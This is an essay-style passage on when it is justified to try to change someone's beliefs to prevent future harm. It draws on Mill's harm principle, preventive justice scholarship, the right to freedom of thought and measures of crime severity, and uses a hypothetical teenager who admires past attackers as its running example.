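# Risk thresholds for intervening on beliefs before any harm occurs

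## What it means to act on a belief before any harm

A risk threshold for intervening on beliefs is a rule about when someone may try to change what another person believes or values because of harm that person might do later. It sets how probable, severe and near the harm must be. Teachers, doctors and police officers have long made such judgements, and companies that run AI chat services now make them too. Lawyers treat the problem as part of preventive justice, the law and ethics of restricting or treating people for what they may do rather than what they have done. Philosophers approach it through the ethics of risk.

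In a hypothetical case, a 17-year-old in an English town spends his evenings on a public forum, praising the bravery of men who carried out attacks some years ago. He owns no weapon and has not looked for one, and he has no target, date or accomplice. A classmate shows the posts to a teacher, who has to decide what to do.

The boy has also broken no law, although British terrorism law covers much that happens before an attack. Lucia Zedner, a criminal lawyer at Oxford, described its reach in 2010 in the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Pre-crime and pre-punishment*. The Terrorism Act 2006 prohibits statements that members of the public are likely to understand as direct or indirect encouragement of terrorism. It also sets a maximum sentence of life for any conduct in preparation for a terrorist act, provided the person intends to commit one or help someone else do so. With that intent,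 buying a map or a railway timetable can be enough. So the 17-year-old's posts must express admiration without encouraging anyone to follow the example, and he must not yet intend to commit a terrorist act or help with one.

### Punishing, stopping and changing a mind

The 17-year-old has done nothing to be punished for, and he is not attempting anything that could be stopped. John Stuart Mill held in *On Liberty* (1859) that a public authority, or even a private person, who sees someone "evidently preparing to commit a crime" may step in before the crime is committed. But the 17-year-old is not preparing anything either, so the only intervention left is to change what he believes, because of what he may do if he goes on believing it.

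Preemptive influence is any deliberate attempt to change a person's beliefs or values to prevent a harm they have not yet begun. The purpose is part of the definition. A stranger who argues with a boy on a forum because he finds the boy's politics stupid is not exercising preemptive influence, but a youth worker who uses the same words to prevent an attack is. Watching the boy's account or locking up the kitchen knives would be a different kind of prevention, because neither tries to change his beliefs.

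Preemptive influence takes several forms. In open argument, someone tells a person that they are wrong and why. An offered service, such as mentoring or counselling, is help the person can refuse. Covert steering influences someone without their knowledge, for instance when a company alters what the person's feed shows. In compulsory treatment, a court or clinic makes the person attend sessions meant to change their outlook. These forms differ in intrusiveness, which is how far an intervention bypasses a person's consent, awareness or reasoning, and how much it burdens them.

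### What a threshold has to specify

Probability is the chance that the person will do the harm within a stated period. The period matters because a chance that is small over a month may be much larger over ten years. Severity is how bad the harm would be, and nearness is how soon it would happen.

The standard technical meaning of "risk" is probability multiplied by severity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007). The risk of an accident, for example, might be the number of deaths to expect from it. This measure leaves out time. An attack tonight and an attack in ten years can have the same expected number of deaths, but the later one leaves ten years in which the would-be attacker may change his mind, or a friend may persuade him to. A risk threshold is therefore the combination of probability, severity and nearness in time at which a given kind of intervention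 becomes permissible.

The words "a given kind of intervention" matter as much as the three quantities. Two officials may agree on the boy's chances of hurting someone and still disagree about whether he is dangerous enough, because one has in mind a talk with a teacher and the other a court order. Mill faced the same problem with the sale of poisons, which a few buyers want for murder and most want for some honest use. In *On Liberty*, he accepted a warning label and a register in which the seller records the buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose. He rejected a rule requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because honest buyers would sometimes find the poison impossible to get and would always find it expensive. The poison is equally deadly under each rule, but the rules place different burdens on people who mean no harm, and a threshold that doesn't specify the intervention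 ignores those burdens.

### Mill's harm principle

Most later argument about these limits starts from Mill's harm principle. Mill argued that society may use power over a person against his will only "to prevent harm to others". The person's own good, physical or moral, is a reason for "remonstrating with him, or reasoning with him, or persuading him", but not for compelling him or punishing him if he refuses. Mill counted the moral coercion of public opinion as compulsion, along with legal penalties.

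On this view, compulsory treatment needs a risk threshold but open argument does not. Anyone may try to talk the 17-year-old out of his admiration, even if there is no chance that he will hurt someone. An offered service counts as persuasion as long as he can refuse it without penalty, which is less clear when the police make the offer. Covert steering is hard to classify because it neither forces him nor gives him reasons, and a principle based on the contrast between persuading and compelling gives little guidance on it.

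Mill argues in *On Liberty* that only damage to others, "or probability of damage", can justify interference, but that it does not always do so. He therefore counted risk as well as actual injury, but gave no figure for how much risk was needed. Everyone who has since applied the principle to prevention has had to set a threshold, explicitly or implicitly.

Mill excluded children and anyone below the legal age of adulthood from his principle, on the ground that those who still need other people's care "must be protected against their own actions". In England that age is 18, so the principle does not yet cover the 17-year-old, and his parents and teachers may do things for his good that nobody may do to an adult. But this exception offers limited support for intervening, because it exists to protect the young person and does not imply that adults may change his politics for the safety of strangers.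 He will also turn 18 in a few months, and neither his opinions nor the danger he poses need change when he does.

Mill's best-known illustration concerns corn-dealers, whom poor people blamed for high bread prices. *On Liberty* argues that the press should be free to publish the opinion that corn-dealers starve the poor, but that a man may justly be punished for delivering it aloud to an excited mob outside a corn-dealer's house, or for handing it round the same mob on a placard. The opinion is no more or less true outside the house, but it is more likely to lead to violence there, and sooner. Legal tests of imminence rely on much the same contrast.

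Mill's example only partly applies to the 17-year-old. Mill would punish the speaker for instigating the mob, but he proposed nothing to change what the speaker or the mob believed. It is also unclear whether a forum is more like the press or the crowd at the door. Posts that strangers read alone over several weeks resemble the press. A group chat whose members are egging one another on late at night is closer to the crowd, although its target may be hundreds of miles away.

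Mill warned in *On Liberty* that the preventive function of government is "far more liable to be abused, to the prejudice of liberty" than its punitive function, because someone can represent almost any legitimate freedom as making some crime easier. The 17-year-old reads about past attacks, keeps odd hours and has few friends. A worried adult could treat each of these facts as a warning sign, but each is true of a great many teenagers.

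### Preventive justice and the presumption of innocence

*Preventive Justice*, by Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner (2014), is the fullest modern treatment of that danger. It covers coercive measures that the state takes to prevent harm, including stop-and-search, detention before trial, civil orders against antisocial behaviour, offences of preparation, indefinite detention of prisoners whom a court thinks dangerous, quarantine, and parts of immigration law. Legal scholars had written at length about what justifies punishment, but much less about what justifies these measures.

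Ashworth and Zedner accept that the state has a duty to protect people from harm. Carvalho (2015), in *Review of Preventive Justice*, stresses that their history presents prevention as a concern of the liberal state from the start, not a recent aberration. They also hold that the state has a duty of justice, which requires it to respect individual rights and treat people as responsible agents. The two duties conflict because prevention works best early, when there is little evidence and the person may be entirely innocent. Ashworth and Zedner object that the state usually puts prevention first. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought preventive justice preferable "in all respects" to punishing justice, but the University of Oxford Faculty of Law's *Preventive Justice Project*, an account of the research behind the book, considers that view too strong. Security measures can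 weaken an older kind of security, the individual's security against the state.

Two ideas lie behind the duty of justice. The first is the presumption of innocence, which forbids the state to treat a person as guilty until it has proved that he committed an offence. Strictly, this concerns the past. For the future, lawyers sometimes speak of a presumption of harmlessness, under which officials should assume that a person will do no harm until they have good evidence otherwise. The second idea is that a person is a responsible agent, whose future is partly up to him. Zedner, writing for the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, objected that punishment in advance closes the "window of moral opportunity" in which someone can still choose to do right. The 17-year-old may look at a knife one day and put it back, and a state that has already treated him as an attacker has disregarded his ability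 to make that choice.

How strongly this counts against preemptive influence depends on the form the influence takes. Someone who argues openly with the boy assumes that he can weigh reasons and change his mind, and so recognizes him as a responsible agent about as fully as anyone can. Covert steering does not assume this. Compulsory treatment may even combine the faults of punishment and covert steering, if it restricts him and then tries to change his outlook as though he could not judge for himself.

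Carvalho argues that Ashworth and Zedner's book mostly carries the principles of punishment over into prevention, and that they therefore treat the liberal model of criminal law as the solution without asking whether it is part of the problem. The criticism seems fair, but applying these principles to beliefs leaves a further gap, because they are designed to restrain coercion, and much preemptive influence is not coercive, or not openly so. A mentor whom the boy is free to turn away passes nearly every test meant for a detention order. Ashworth and Zedner did give a section of the book to Prevent, Britain's programme for drawing people away from terrorism. The campaign group Prevent Watch notes that they returned to it in a 2019 article on the side effects of preventive measures.

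### Imposing a risk, and being wrong about one

Defenders of early action often reply that other people have rights too, including a right not to live under threat. Risk imposition means exposing someone to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, begins with a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping victim. The chamber is empty and the victim never finds out. Nobody is harmed, yet the man has plainly wronged the victim, and a bystander could rightly have used force to stop him. But a man who makes toast also exposes his neighbour to a minute chance of dying in a fire, and the neighbour has no right to be free of that risk.

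The size of a risk does not settle whether someone does wrong by creating it. Smith uses a second shooter to argue that even a small risk can infringe a right. The shooter picks his revolver at random from a huge collection in which only one gun is loaded, with a single bullet. With enough guns, the risk is smaller than the toaster's, but it still seems right to stop him by force.

The 17-year-old fits neither example well. He has aimed nothing at anybody, and if he ever does hurt someone, the harm will result from a decision he has not yet made. It is doubtful that merely holding an opinion imposes a risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends looking beyond probability and severity to the acts by which people take and impose risks, including who contributes to a risk, with what intentions, and who benefits. Interveners impose risks too. A police visit exposes the boy to a chance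 of shame and suspicion, and it may backfire, for instance by driving a harmless person towards violence.

The chance that an intervention will harm a harmless person depends heavily on the base rate, the share of a population that will do the harm in a stated period. For terrorist violence, the base rate is very low. *Risk assessment and the prevention of radicalization from nonviolence into terrorism* lists this among the main difficulties in assessing people who may be moving toward an attack, along with the variety of terrorism and the shortage of strong evidence about risk factors. Better tools have not yet removed the problem. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (2025), a review, found the research too weak to recommend one tool over another for specific groups, though it describes them as useful checklists.

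A false positive is a person judged dangerous who would have done no harm if left alone. A method's positive predictive value is the share of the people it flags who would do the harm. When the base rate is very low, even a careful method can flag mostly false positives. Some false alarms are worth having. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a suspected defect in an aircraft engine, where it is better to delay the flight and find the engine sound than to take off and find it faulty. But a false alarm about an engine only causes a delay, and mechanics can take the engine apart to learn whether the alarm was false. Nobody can check the boy that way. If a mentor spends a year with him and he never attacks anyone, an observer can't tell whether the mentor prevented a murder or befriended a teenager who was never going to commit one.

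### The order of the decisions

Anyone who sets or judges a threshold for intervening on a person's belief must first decide whether a belief may be a target at all, because a strict view of freedom of thought would rule out some kinds of influence at any level of risk. If it may, they must then decide which harms count and how severe they must be, since only then can they estimate how probable and how near those harms are. These answers must form a single rule that also covers cases in which nobody knows the probability. For such cases, some people appeal to the precautionary principle, the family of rules that permit or require action against a serious harm before anyone has established how probable it is. The strength of the influence comes last because it depends on all the other answers. The UK's Prevent programme applies one set of answers, and the safeguards that AI chat services use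 to identify users who may turn violent apply another.

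## Whether a belief may be a target at all

Anyone who sets a risk threshold assumes that enough danger can justify an intervention. Under human rights law, no amount of danger justifies an intervention that invades a person's thoughts. If the law is right, some ways of changing the 17-year-old's mind would be wrong even if he were almost certain to kill someone, and whoever sets the threshold has to exclude them before estimating the danger.

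### Holding a belief and manifesting it

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Lawyers distinguish between holding a belief, which belongs to the *forum internum*, and manifesting it in conduct. States may limit the conduct by law where necessary to protect public safety, order, health, morals or the rights of others, but they may never interfere with the inner belief, even in a public emergency. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, applies this protection to thought "on all matters", so the protection covers political as well as religious beliefs.

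The treaty therefore gives absolute protection to the 17-year-old's admiration for attackers. His posts have only the qualified protection it gives to expression, so Parliament could forbid some posts of this kind if public safety required it.

The boundary is less clear than this suggests, because people often work out what they think by writing it down. Some scholars argue that diaries, search histories and the contents of a phone can be part of a person's thinking, and so deserve absolute protection too. As the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, Shaheed (2021) warned in his report *Freedom of thought* that this would cause complications, for example in the justice system, and noted that the right to privacy already gives such material qualified protection. The question matters for preemptive influence because adults often know about a boy's state of mind only from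 his posts and searches.

### What violates freedom of thought

Shaheed's report was the first attempt within the UN to describe the content of the right to freedom of thought comprehensively. More than 100 national constitutions recognize the right, but the European Court of Human Rights has avoided ruling on it, and the Human Rights Committee has considered it at most once. Shaheed therefore offered four possible elements of the right, drawn from case law and commentary, without claiming that they were settled law. Three are prohibitions on forcing people to disclose their thoughts, punishing them for their thoughts, and impermissibly altering their thoughts. The fourth requires states to provide an environment in which people can think freely.

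The ban on forced disclosure means nobody may compel a person to reveal his thoughts. A teacher may ask the 17-year-old whether he would ever copy the men he praises, but the student may decline to answer. The ban on punishment covers beliefs, desires, fantasies and intentions that the person has not carried out. It applies even if the authorities read the person's mind correctly, so better methods of detecting dangerous thoughts would not justify punishing them.

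Impermissible alteration is the element most relevant to preemptive influence. Shaheed divided it into coercion, modification and manipulation. Coercion uses force or threats. The Human Rights Committee has counted threats of violence or criminal penalties as coercive, as well as restrictions on access to education, medical care or employment. Modification means directly altering brain chemistry or brain function without free and informed consent. Manipulation works through a person's psychology and is much harder to define.

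Persuasion is outside all three categories. The treaty's drafters reasoned that coercion should not include "moral or intellectual persuasion", and an organization that Shaheed consulted observed that freedom of thought does not "shield the individual from the thoughts of others". A teacher who tells the boy that the attackers were cowards does not violate his freedom of thought, and neither does a youth worker who offers to meet him every week. But if the school lets him stay only if he attends the meetings, it is threatening his education, which the Committee would probably call coercion.

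For suspected manipulation, Shaheed proposed asking whether the person consented, whether a reasonable person would notice the influence, whether the influencer exploits an imbalance of power, and whether the influence causes or intends harm. A company that secretly filled the boy's feed with interviews with survivors of attacks would do badly on consent, concealment and power. It could reply that it meant no harm and hoped to prevent some. Commentators disagree about whether manipulation requires harm, and Shaheed noted that influence that undermines rational decision-making may violate the right even if its aim is "a commonly held good". The company could therefore violate the right even if it aimed to prevent a murder. The boy's age also counts against the company, since Shaheed would give more weight to the imbalance of power when someone filters what children see online.

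These tests weaken the claim that the right is absolute. Officials may not weigh a person's dangerousness against his freedom of thought, but they must still judge case by case whether an influence on his thinking is impermissible, and they could let his dangerousness affect that judgement. Shaheed did not list dangerousness as a factor, but he said that his list was incomplete and that the importance of each factor could vary from case to case.

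### The hardest case for an absolute ban

Suppose a man will certainly kill hundreds of people unless someone secretly changes his beliefs. An absolute ban forbids the change, but letting hundreds die to protect one person's thoughts seems terrible.

Defenders of the ban can reply that the state has plenty of other ways to stop him. A man on his way to kill hundreds of people will usually have done something outward, such as acquiring a weapon or choosing a place, and the police can arrest him for it. The ban would lead to deaths only if he had done nothing outward and open argument could not persuade him. But then nobody would have much reason to be certain about what he was going to do. The example is troubling because it stipulates what he will do, which people who intervene early almost never know.

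The reply does not remove the problem, because covert influence might still save a few lives across many uncertain cases. Someone who accepts the ban has to accept that loss, as people already do when they refuse to let the police torture suspects. Someone unwilling to do so should treat the ban as a very strong presumption, which would make the risk threshold for covert influence extremely high but not infinite.

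### Containing a doctrine

Some liberal philosophers ask what a free society may do about people who reject the values on which it depends. John Rawls wrote in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that the permanent presence of doctrines hostile to democratic freedoms "gives us the practical task of containing them—like war and disease". He said little about how to contain them, but he thought that restricting political speech always involved "at least a partial suspension of democracy", and he would have allowed such restrictions only in a constitutional emergency.

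Jonathan Quong went further in a 2004 article, "The Rights of Unreasonable Citizens", and in his book *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011). Pennanen sets out the argument in *Political Liberalism and the Preventive Containment of Unreasonable Beliefs and Behavior*. Quong calls a view unreasonable if it rejects society as a fair system of cooperation, the freedom and equality of citizens, or the fact that free people will reasonably disagree about religion and morality. He argues that a liberal society is stable only if enough citizens accept these ideas on principle, so the state has a reason to stop unreasonable views from spreading before there is an emergency. Quong writes that there is "no right to be unreasonable". People who hold such views keep the ordinary rights of citizens, but he argues that those rights do not protect them when they pursue unreasonable aims.

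Quong still thinks the state should consider how real the threat is. A reclusive religious community such as the Amish poses little danger to the liberal order, while an active political movement may pose more. He makes a partial exception for education. Illiberal schooling may damage a child's capacity to understand and act on principles of justice, which can justify intervention even if the threat to society is low. The 17-year-old's school would therefore have a reason to teach him about equal citizenship whether or not he is likely to attack anyone.

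In *Politicizing Political Liberalism*, Badano and Nuti (2024) divide containment into escalating stages. Schools may teach liberal values at any time. If democratic institutions begin to weaken, ordinary citizens, political parties and local governments acquire duties to resist illiberal views. These include a "duty of pressure", which requires citizens to challenge the political opinions of people they know in the hope of changing their minds. Legal repression is permissible only when institutions face a real threat and people have already tried softer measures.

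This scheme resembles a risk threshold, since stronger measures require a more serious threat, but the threat must be to a country's institutions. The 17-year-old might kill several people without endangering democracy. A party official who wants to take the vote away from a minority is a much clearer target for containment, even if he never hurts anyone. It also isn't obvious that the boy's views are unreasonable in the required sense, since he could think the attackers brave and still believe that their victims were his equals. Theories of containment therefore offer less support for preventing individual violence than Rawls's comparison with war and disease suggests.

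### Treating dissent as danger

The main objection to containment is that it lets the state decide which opinions are dangerous. Pennanen collects several versions. Michele Bocchiola argued that officials may find it almost impossible to tell whether a perceived threat is real. Martha Nussbaum argued that Rawls's theoretical standards of reasonableness are so strict that they exclude doctrines, including major religions, whose followers respect their fellow citizens. Cass Sunstein's work on group polarization suggests that excluding people from public debate may also backfire, because people who discuss their views only with people who agree with them tend to become more extreme.

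In *Unreasonableness and Rights*, Hillel Steiner objects to Quong's principle itself, arguing that conduct may be prohibited for violating other people's rights but not merely for being unreasonable. This would move attention from what the 17-year-old thinks about equality to whether he will injure somebody.

Critics of radicalisation policy argue that governments have already moved in the opposite direction. Antonelli (2026), in *The Anderton Dilemma*, describes how officials reinterpret political conflict as personal vulnerability, then treat that vulnerability as a risk, and then use the risk to justify administrative action. In the Netherlands, for example, teachers and youth workers learn to look for withdrawal, sudden ideological rigidity and grievances expressed in absolute terms, and a referral does not require a crime. Antonelli points out that many movements that governments once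 considered subversive later brought about social change. A policy that treats radical opinions as early symptoms of violence might have diverted some of their members.

Mythen and Baillergeau (2021), in *Considering strategies designed to counter radicalisation*, criticize the 2015 guidance for Britain's Prevent programme, which defined extremism as "vocal or active opposition to British values", including democracy, the rule of law and individual liberty. They argue that this definition is so vague that people who criticize the government risk being labelled extremists. They also cite a leaked document in which counter-terrorism police listed Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest group, alongside the neo-Nazi group National Action, and encouraged referrals of young people who supported its values. The police acknowledged that Extinction Rebellion was "non-violent against persons", but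 objected that it wanted to change the system and encouraged people to break the law.

A defender of containment could say that the police misapplied the idea. A climate protester who blocks a road need not deny that others are free and equal, and Badano and Nuti hold that disruption, and sometimes violence, can be a reasonable response to severe injustice. But the values in the British definition are close to the ones philosophers use, and police officers had to apply them. Careful distinctions also give little protection if a teacher with a day's training cannot apply them.

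The critics have shown that such policies can treat dissent as danger, but not how often they do. Antonelli analyses concepts and institutions rather than counting cases, and he accepts that the sequence he describes "does not necessarily criminalise dissent". The leaked document is a single example. Their objection is still a good reason to define the harm as violence or another violation of rights, and to treat an opinion only as possible evidence that such harm is coming.

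### Becoming liable to intervention

Even if an intervention is of a permissible kind, imposing it on a particular person needs a justification. The usual justification for punishment is that the person has committed a crime, which the 17-year-old has not. Legal philosophers have looked for another justification in the ethics of self-defence.

Ferzan (2014), in *Preventive Justice and the Presumption of Innocence*, compares two people who threaten someone's life. One points a gun at his victim and says he will kill him. The other is an innocent man whom a murderer has pushed down a well, and who will crush the person at the bottom unless that person destroys him with a ray gun. Only the gunman has done something to lose his right not to be attacked, a partial loss of rights that Ferzan calls "liability". If killing the falling man is permissible at all, it must be because nobody can fairly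 expect the person below to die in his place.

A gunman who culpably threatens someone makes it permissible for others to act on the prediction that he will shoot, so he can't complain that he might have missed or changed his mind. Alexander and Ferzan's *Danger* extends this reasoning to responsible but dangerous people whom the state wants to restrain before they commit a crime. They see this as an alternative to expanding the criminal law to punish people who have not yet done anything culpable.

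Ferzan sets two conditions for liability. The person must intend to cause harm, or be willing to take an unjustified risk of causing it, and he must have acted on that intention or willingness. She requires an act because a state that could intervene on intentions alone would be likely to abuse the power. Once an official body had established both conditions, an agency could supervise the person to prevent that particular crime. It would review the case at set times and end the supervision when someone showed that the person had given up the intention.

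The 17-year-old meets neither condition, because he doesn't intend an attack and his posts don't further one. He might become liable without planning an attack himself if he knew that another forum member was close to violence and kept praising attackers to that member, since he would then be willing to risk someone else's life. If he did become liable, he would have to convince officials that his intention had gone before they ended his supervision, which would put pressure on him to reveal his thoughts. Ferzan's brief sketch leaves this difficulty unresolved.

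Alec Walen, another legal philosopher, argues in *A Punitive Precondition for Preventive Detention* (2011) that the respect a state owes to responsible people requires it to presume that they will obey the law. People can forfeit this presumption by committing crimes. Walen would allow long-term preventive detention only for people convicted of a very serious crime or a series of serious crimes, and only for a limited period. Losing the presumption is part of their punishment. Everyone else must be free to move about, and accountable if they choose to do wrong, because the alternative is to treat them "as potentially dangerous animals".

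The 17-year-old has no convictions and so keeps the presumption in full. A young man who had begun to prepare an attack but had not yet been convicted would also keep it, although Ferzan would let the state supervise him. In Britain the practical difference is small, because preparing a terrorist act is a crime and the police could arrest him for it.

Both theories concern the loss of liberty, so neither rules out open argument. An adult can presume that the boy will obey the law and still tell him that he is wrong about the attackers. Compulsory treatment would deny him the respect that Walen's presumption is based on, even if the state never locked him up.

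### The comparison with quarantine

A person with Ebola may have done nothing wrong, yet most people accept that the state may isolate him. Some philosophers who doubt that anyone deserves punishment use the same reasoning to defend confining dangerous offenders. On their view, the state may confine someone only if he poses a serious threat, but he need not be at fault. The state must use the least restrictive measure that will avert the threat, and look after the welfare of the person it confines.

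If this reasoning applied to beliefs, the 17-year-old's innocence would not protect him, and he would be liable as soon as he was dangerous enough. But a carrier can infect a stranger in a shop without deciding to hurt anyone, while the boy can harm a stranger only by deciding to, and he can hold his opinions all his life without making that decision.

A defender of the analogy might answer that potential victims care about their chance of dying, regardless of whether the danger depends on someone's choice. If nine out of ten people in the boy's position went on to kill, knowing that each could have refused would be little comfort. This answer has some force at such odds, but nobody has evidence that people who merely admire attackers go on to kill at anything like that rate.

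The boy's ability to choose matters even to someone who thinks that nobody is ultimately responsible for his choices, because argument can dissuade a person from violence but can't stop a virus from spreading. A rule requiring the least restrictive measure therefore favours trying open argument before restricting him. Quarantine also restricts a patient's movements, not his opinions, so at most the analogy would support keeping the boy away from weapons or possible victims. Changing his beliefs against his will would be closer to forcing a patient to take a drug, and would need its own justification.

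### What remains for a threshold to decide

If freedom of thought is absolute, no level of risk permits anyone to change the 17-year-old's beliefs by coercion, manipulation or direct interference with his brain. Open persuasion is permissible at any level of risk. A risk threshold would then apply to outward measures, such as limits on what he may post, and perhaps to how persistently the police may offer him help, since the imbalance of power can make repeated offers coercive.

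Badano and Nuti's scheme needs a threshold for the condition of a country's democracy, and leaves the danger from one violent individual to the ordinary law. Ferzan's theory requires the state to prove that the person already has a culpable state of mind and has acted on it. Ferzan tentatively favours proof beyond reasonable doubt, the standard of a criminal trial. Even a confident prediction that the person will probably form such a state of mind next year would not be enough. For Walen, dangerousness can justify long-term detention only after someone has been convicted of a serious crime, so a high risk score cannot justify it for a person with a clean record.

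The quarantine analogy does not require fault, so the threshold is almost the only protection for a harmless person whom officials wrongly judge to be dangerous. All of these views allow a teacher to talk to the 17-year-old and a mentor to offer him help. If he refuses both and still has done nothing, only the quarantine analogy would let the state restrict him solely because of what he might do, and the state would first have to identify a harm serious enough to justify that.

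## Which harms count and how severe they must be

A teacher who says that the 17-year-old might do something terrible has not named a specific harm. The boy might stab people at a mosque, break a shop window, or vote for parties the teacher detests. These call for very different responses, if any, and nobody can estimate how likely a harm is until it is specified.

A usable statement of the harm specifies the act, its likely victims, how badly it would hurt them, and whether anyone could repair the damage. In the boy's case, the harm might be that he kills or badly wounds strangers by copying one of the attacks he admires. "Becoming radicalised" is inadequate because it describes a state of mind, and an official who counts it as the harm no longer has to ask whether the boy will hurt anyone. Waiting to see whether the prediction was right risks less when someone can repair the loss afterwards,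 as an insurer does for a stolen car, than when the harm is irreversible, such as a death.

### Sorell's test for serious crime

In *The Scope of Serious Crime and Preventive Justice* (2016), the philosopher Tom Sorell asks which crimes are grave enough to justify preventive measures, including secret and intrusive ones. He starts from a scale by Andrew von Hirsch and Nils Jareborg that ranks crimes by how much they typically lower a victim's standard of living. Homicide ranks highest because it takes away life. Battery also attacks the body, and humiliation makes it worse, but its effects are temporary. Car theft ranks low because the owner can get another car.

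Sorell thinks this scale neglects crimes such as perjury, bribery and tax fraud, which often have no obvious victim. He borrows Thomas Hobbes's idea that the state exists to keep people safe and modestly prosperous. On this view, crimes that weaken the courts, the police or the welfare system are harmful because people depend on those institutions for protection.

In his final test, a crime is serious if it meets any one of four conditions:

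- It intentionally inflicts a grave harm on an identifiable victim.
- It would undermine institutions that protect a basic standard of living if people committed it generally or in an organized way, and lawmakers have evidence that they do.
- It helps to sustain a market that participants know depends on grave violence, such as the trade in hard drugs.
- It is both large in scale and organized.

Sorell argues that the more serious a crime is, the more justified it is to prevent it, even by means that would normally be immoral if there is no alternative. Police in England may pose as a child online when an adult has proposed a meeting, and arrest the adult for it. Sorell would also accept intrusive surveillance of police officers who take bribes from gangs. He doubts that DVD piracy could justify the same tactics, unless it gave investigators a way into a large criminal organization. A crime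 can therefore be serious enough to justify some preventive measures but not others.

Ashworth and Zedner warned that the logic of prevention justifies whatever reduces the risk, however disproportionate to what the person has done. Sorell replies that shops prevent theft with cameras and guards, and nobody thinks the logic of prevention requires them to shoot shoplifters. His example shows that prevention can be proportionate, but not that governments will keep it so. Sorell himself complains that English courts can give people convicted of fairly minor offences a serious crime prevention order, which may restrict their work, travel and friendships for five years.

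Sorell's argument is about outward measures such as surveillance, arrest and court orders, not forced or covert changes of belief. He is also sceptical about cases like the 17-year-old's. The offence of indirectly encouraging terrorism can cover an approving online comment about a past attack, and he objects that such "poses and gestures may not be steps toward any atrocity at all".

### A killing, a campaign of harassment and a false belief

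A mass killing easily meets Sorell's first condition. If the killers also mean to coerce a government, they attack democratic institutions, and Sorell counts their crime as serious for both reasons. He adds that the deaths account for most of the crime's seriousness, since undermining an institution takes time.

Harassment is harder to classify. Suppose a man may be about to urge his followers to send a local councillor abusive messages, publish her address and telephone her employer. Nobody would physically attack her, but she would lose privacy, dignity and some control over her life. These losses count on von Hirsch and Jareborg's scale, though they rank below loss of life. Abuse from one person might not meet the first condition, but organized abuse from hundreds would meet the fourth. It might also meet the second if councillors across the country were resigning for the same reason.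 The same message can therefore be part of a serious crime or a lesser one, depending on how many other people send one. That seems to reflect what the councillor suffers, but it makes a single sender harder to judge.

Suppose a mother believes that the measles vaccine is poisonous and tells her neighbours to refuse it. She commits no crime, so Sorell's test does not strictly apply to her. Even if Parliament made it a crime, she would not meet the first condition, because she is trying to protect children. She comes closer to meeting the second, because Sorell includes public health laboratories among the institutions that reduce harm, and widespread refusal could undermine a vaccination programme. A child could die as a result, and no harm is more severe or irreversible. But that death would depend on an outbreak and on many parents' decisions, so its severity is a poor guide to how serious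 her action is.

### Measuring severity in days

*The Cambridge Crime Harm Index* (Sherman, Neyroud and Neyroud, 2016) turns the comparisons of harm that courts make in sentencing into a scale. It offers an alternative to crime statistics that count a murder and a shoplifting as one crime each. An offence's weight is the number of days in prison that sentencing guidelines in England and Wales set as the starting point for a first offender, before the court considers aggravating or mitigating factors. If the starting point is a fine, the weight is the time someone would need to work at the minimum wage to pay it.

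| Offence | Weight in days |
|---|---|
| Homicide | 5,475 |
| Rape | 1,825 |
| Grievous bodily harm with intent | 1,460 |
| Robbery | 365 |
| Arson | 33 |
| Burglary of a home | 20 |
| Theft from a shop | 2 |
| Common assault | 1 |

One homicide weighs as much as three rapes or fifteen robberies. Between 2002/03 and 2011/12, the number of tabulated crimes fell by 37 per cent, but the weighted total fell by only about a fifth, because much of the decline was in vandalism and theft, which carry low weights.

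Sherman and colleagues chose the starting points in sentencing guidelines as weights because they are stable, cost nothing to collect, and have some democratic authority, since Parliament had delegated the guidelines to an official council. Maximum sentences reflect rare cases, actual sentences depend partly on the offender's record, and surveys of victims cannot cover murder.

The index is a useful check on intuition when setting a risk threshold, but it leaves out much. Ten deaths count as 54,750 days whether a gangster killed to settle a score or a terrorist killed to frighten a city away from its trains, because the index adds nothing for fear or damage to political institutions. The published table has no row for harassment, and adding up the messages as separate minor offences would miss their cumulative effect on someone who has received forty. The vaccine sceptic scores zero because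 she has committed no offence.

The index also excludes offences that the police uncover on their own initiative, because those figures measure police effort more than harm to the public. This makes sense for crime statistics, but it would tend to exclude plots that the police discover before anyone is hurt. The index's designers wanted to separate harm from blame, but it doesn't fully do so because intent is part of the definition of some offences. Its weights also repeat any mistakes in the guidelines. Sorell remarks that measures based on sentence length or public opinion are of little use in justifying sentences. They are no better at proving that a harm is grave enough to justify prevention.

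### Harms that no single believer causes

Some of the harms people fear from extreme opinions are caused by many people together. One contemptuous remark about Muslims may do little damage, but if hundreds of people make such remarks every week, a Muslim family may stop going out. Similarly, one voter who would be glad to see elections abolished cannot abolish them alone.

The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg used the term "accumulative harm" for harm that many people's actions cause together, although no single person's action would be enough to cause it (Kernohan, *Rights against Polluters*). For example, no single car emits enough exhaust to hurt anybody, but many cars can make the air unhealthy. Feinberg also proposed a rule for weighing the gravity of a harm against its probability.

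In *Harm to Others* (1984), Feinberg proposed that a public authority decide how much pollution is tolerable and allocate it, so that a polluter does wrong by exceeding his share. Without such a scheme, it is hard to say whose pollution was wrongful. Kernohan argues that individual rights cannot justify protecting people from this kind of pollution, and that regulators should aim to prevent harm to people's interests instead. If he is right, Steiner's view that the state may prohibit conduct only for violating rights would rule out regulating many accumulative harms.

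This approach works much better for exhaust emissions than for opinions, because no authority can decide how much contempt a society can tolerate and give each citizen a quota. Opinions also don't add up the way gases do, since one speech may persuade thousands of people and another may put them off.

Intervening on one person is harder still to justify. *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* gives the example of taking a single driver off the road, which would leave climate change just as bad. Changing the 17-year-old's mind would have almost no effect on overall hatred, but he would bear the whole burden of the intervention. An emissions standard at least applies to every driver, whereas assigning a mentor to one boy, while thousands of others post the same things, singles him out because a classmate happened to show his posts to a teacher.

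Some people contribute far more to the total harm than others. Changing the mind of a preacher with a million followers might noticeably reduce it. For everyone else, the equivalent of an emissions standard for cars is a measure addressed to the whole public, such as school lessons about equal citizenship. Sorell's second condition similarly concerns what would happen if people generally committed perjury. Those consequences are a good reason for a law that binds everybody but a poor reason for choosing one person to influence.

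### Britain's wide definition

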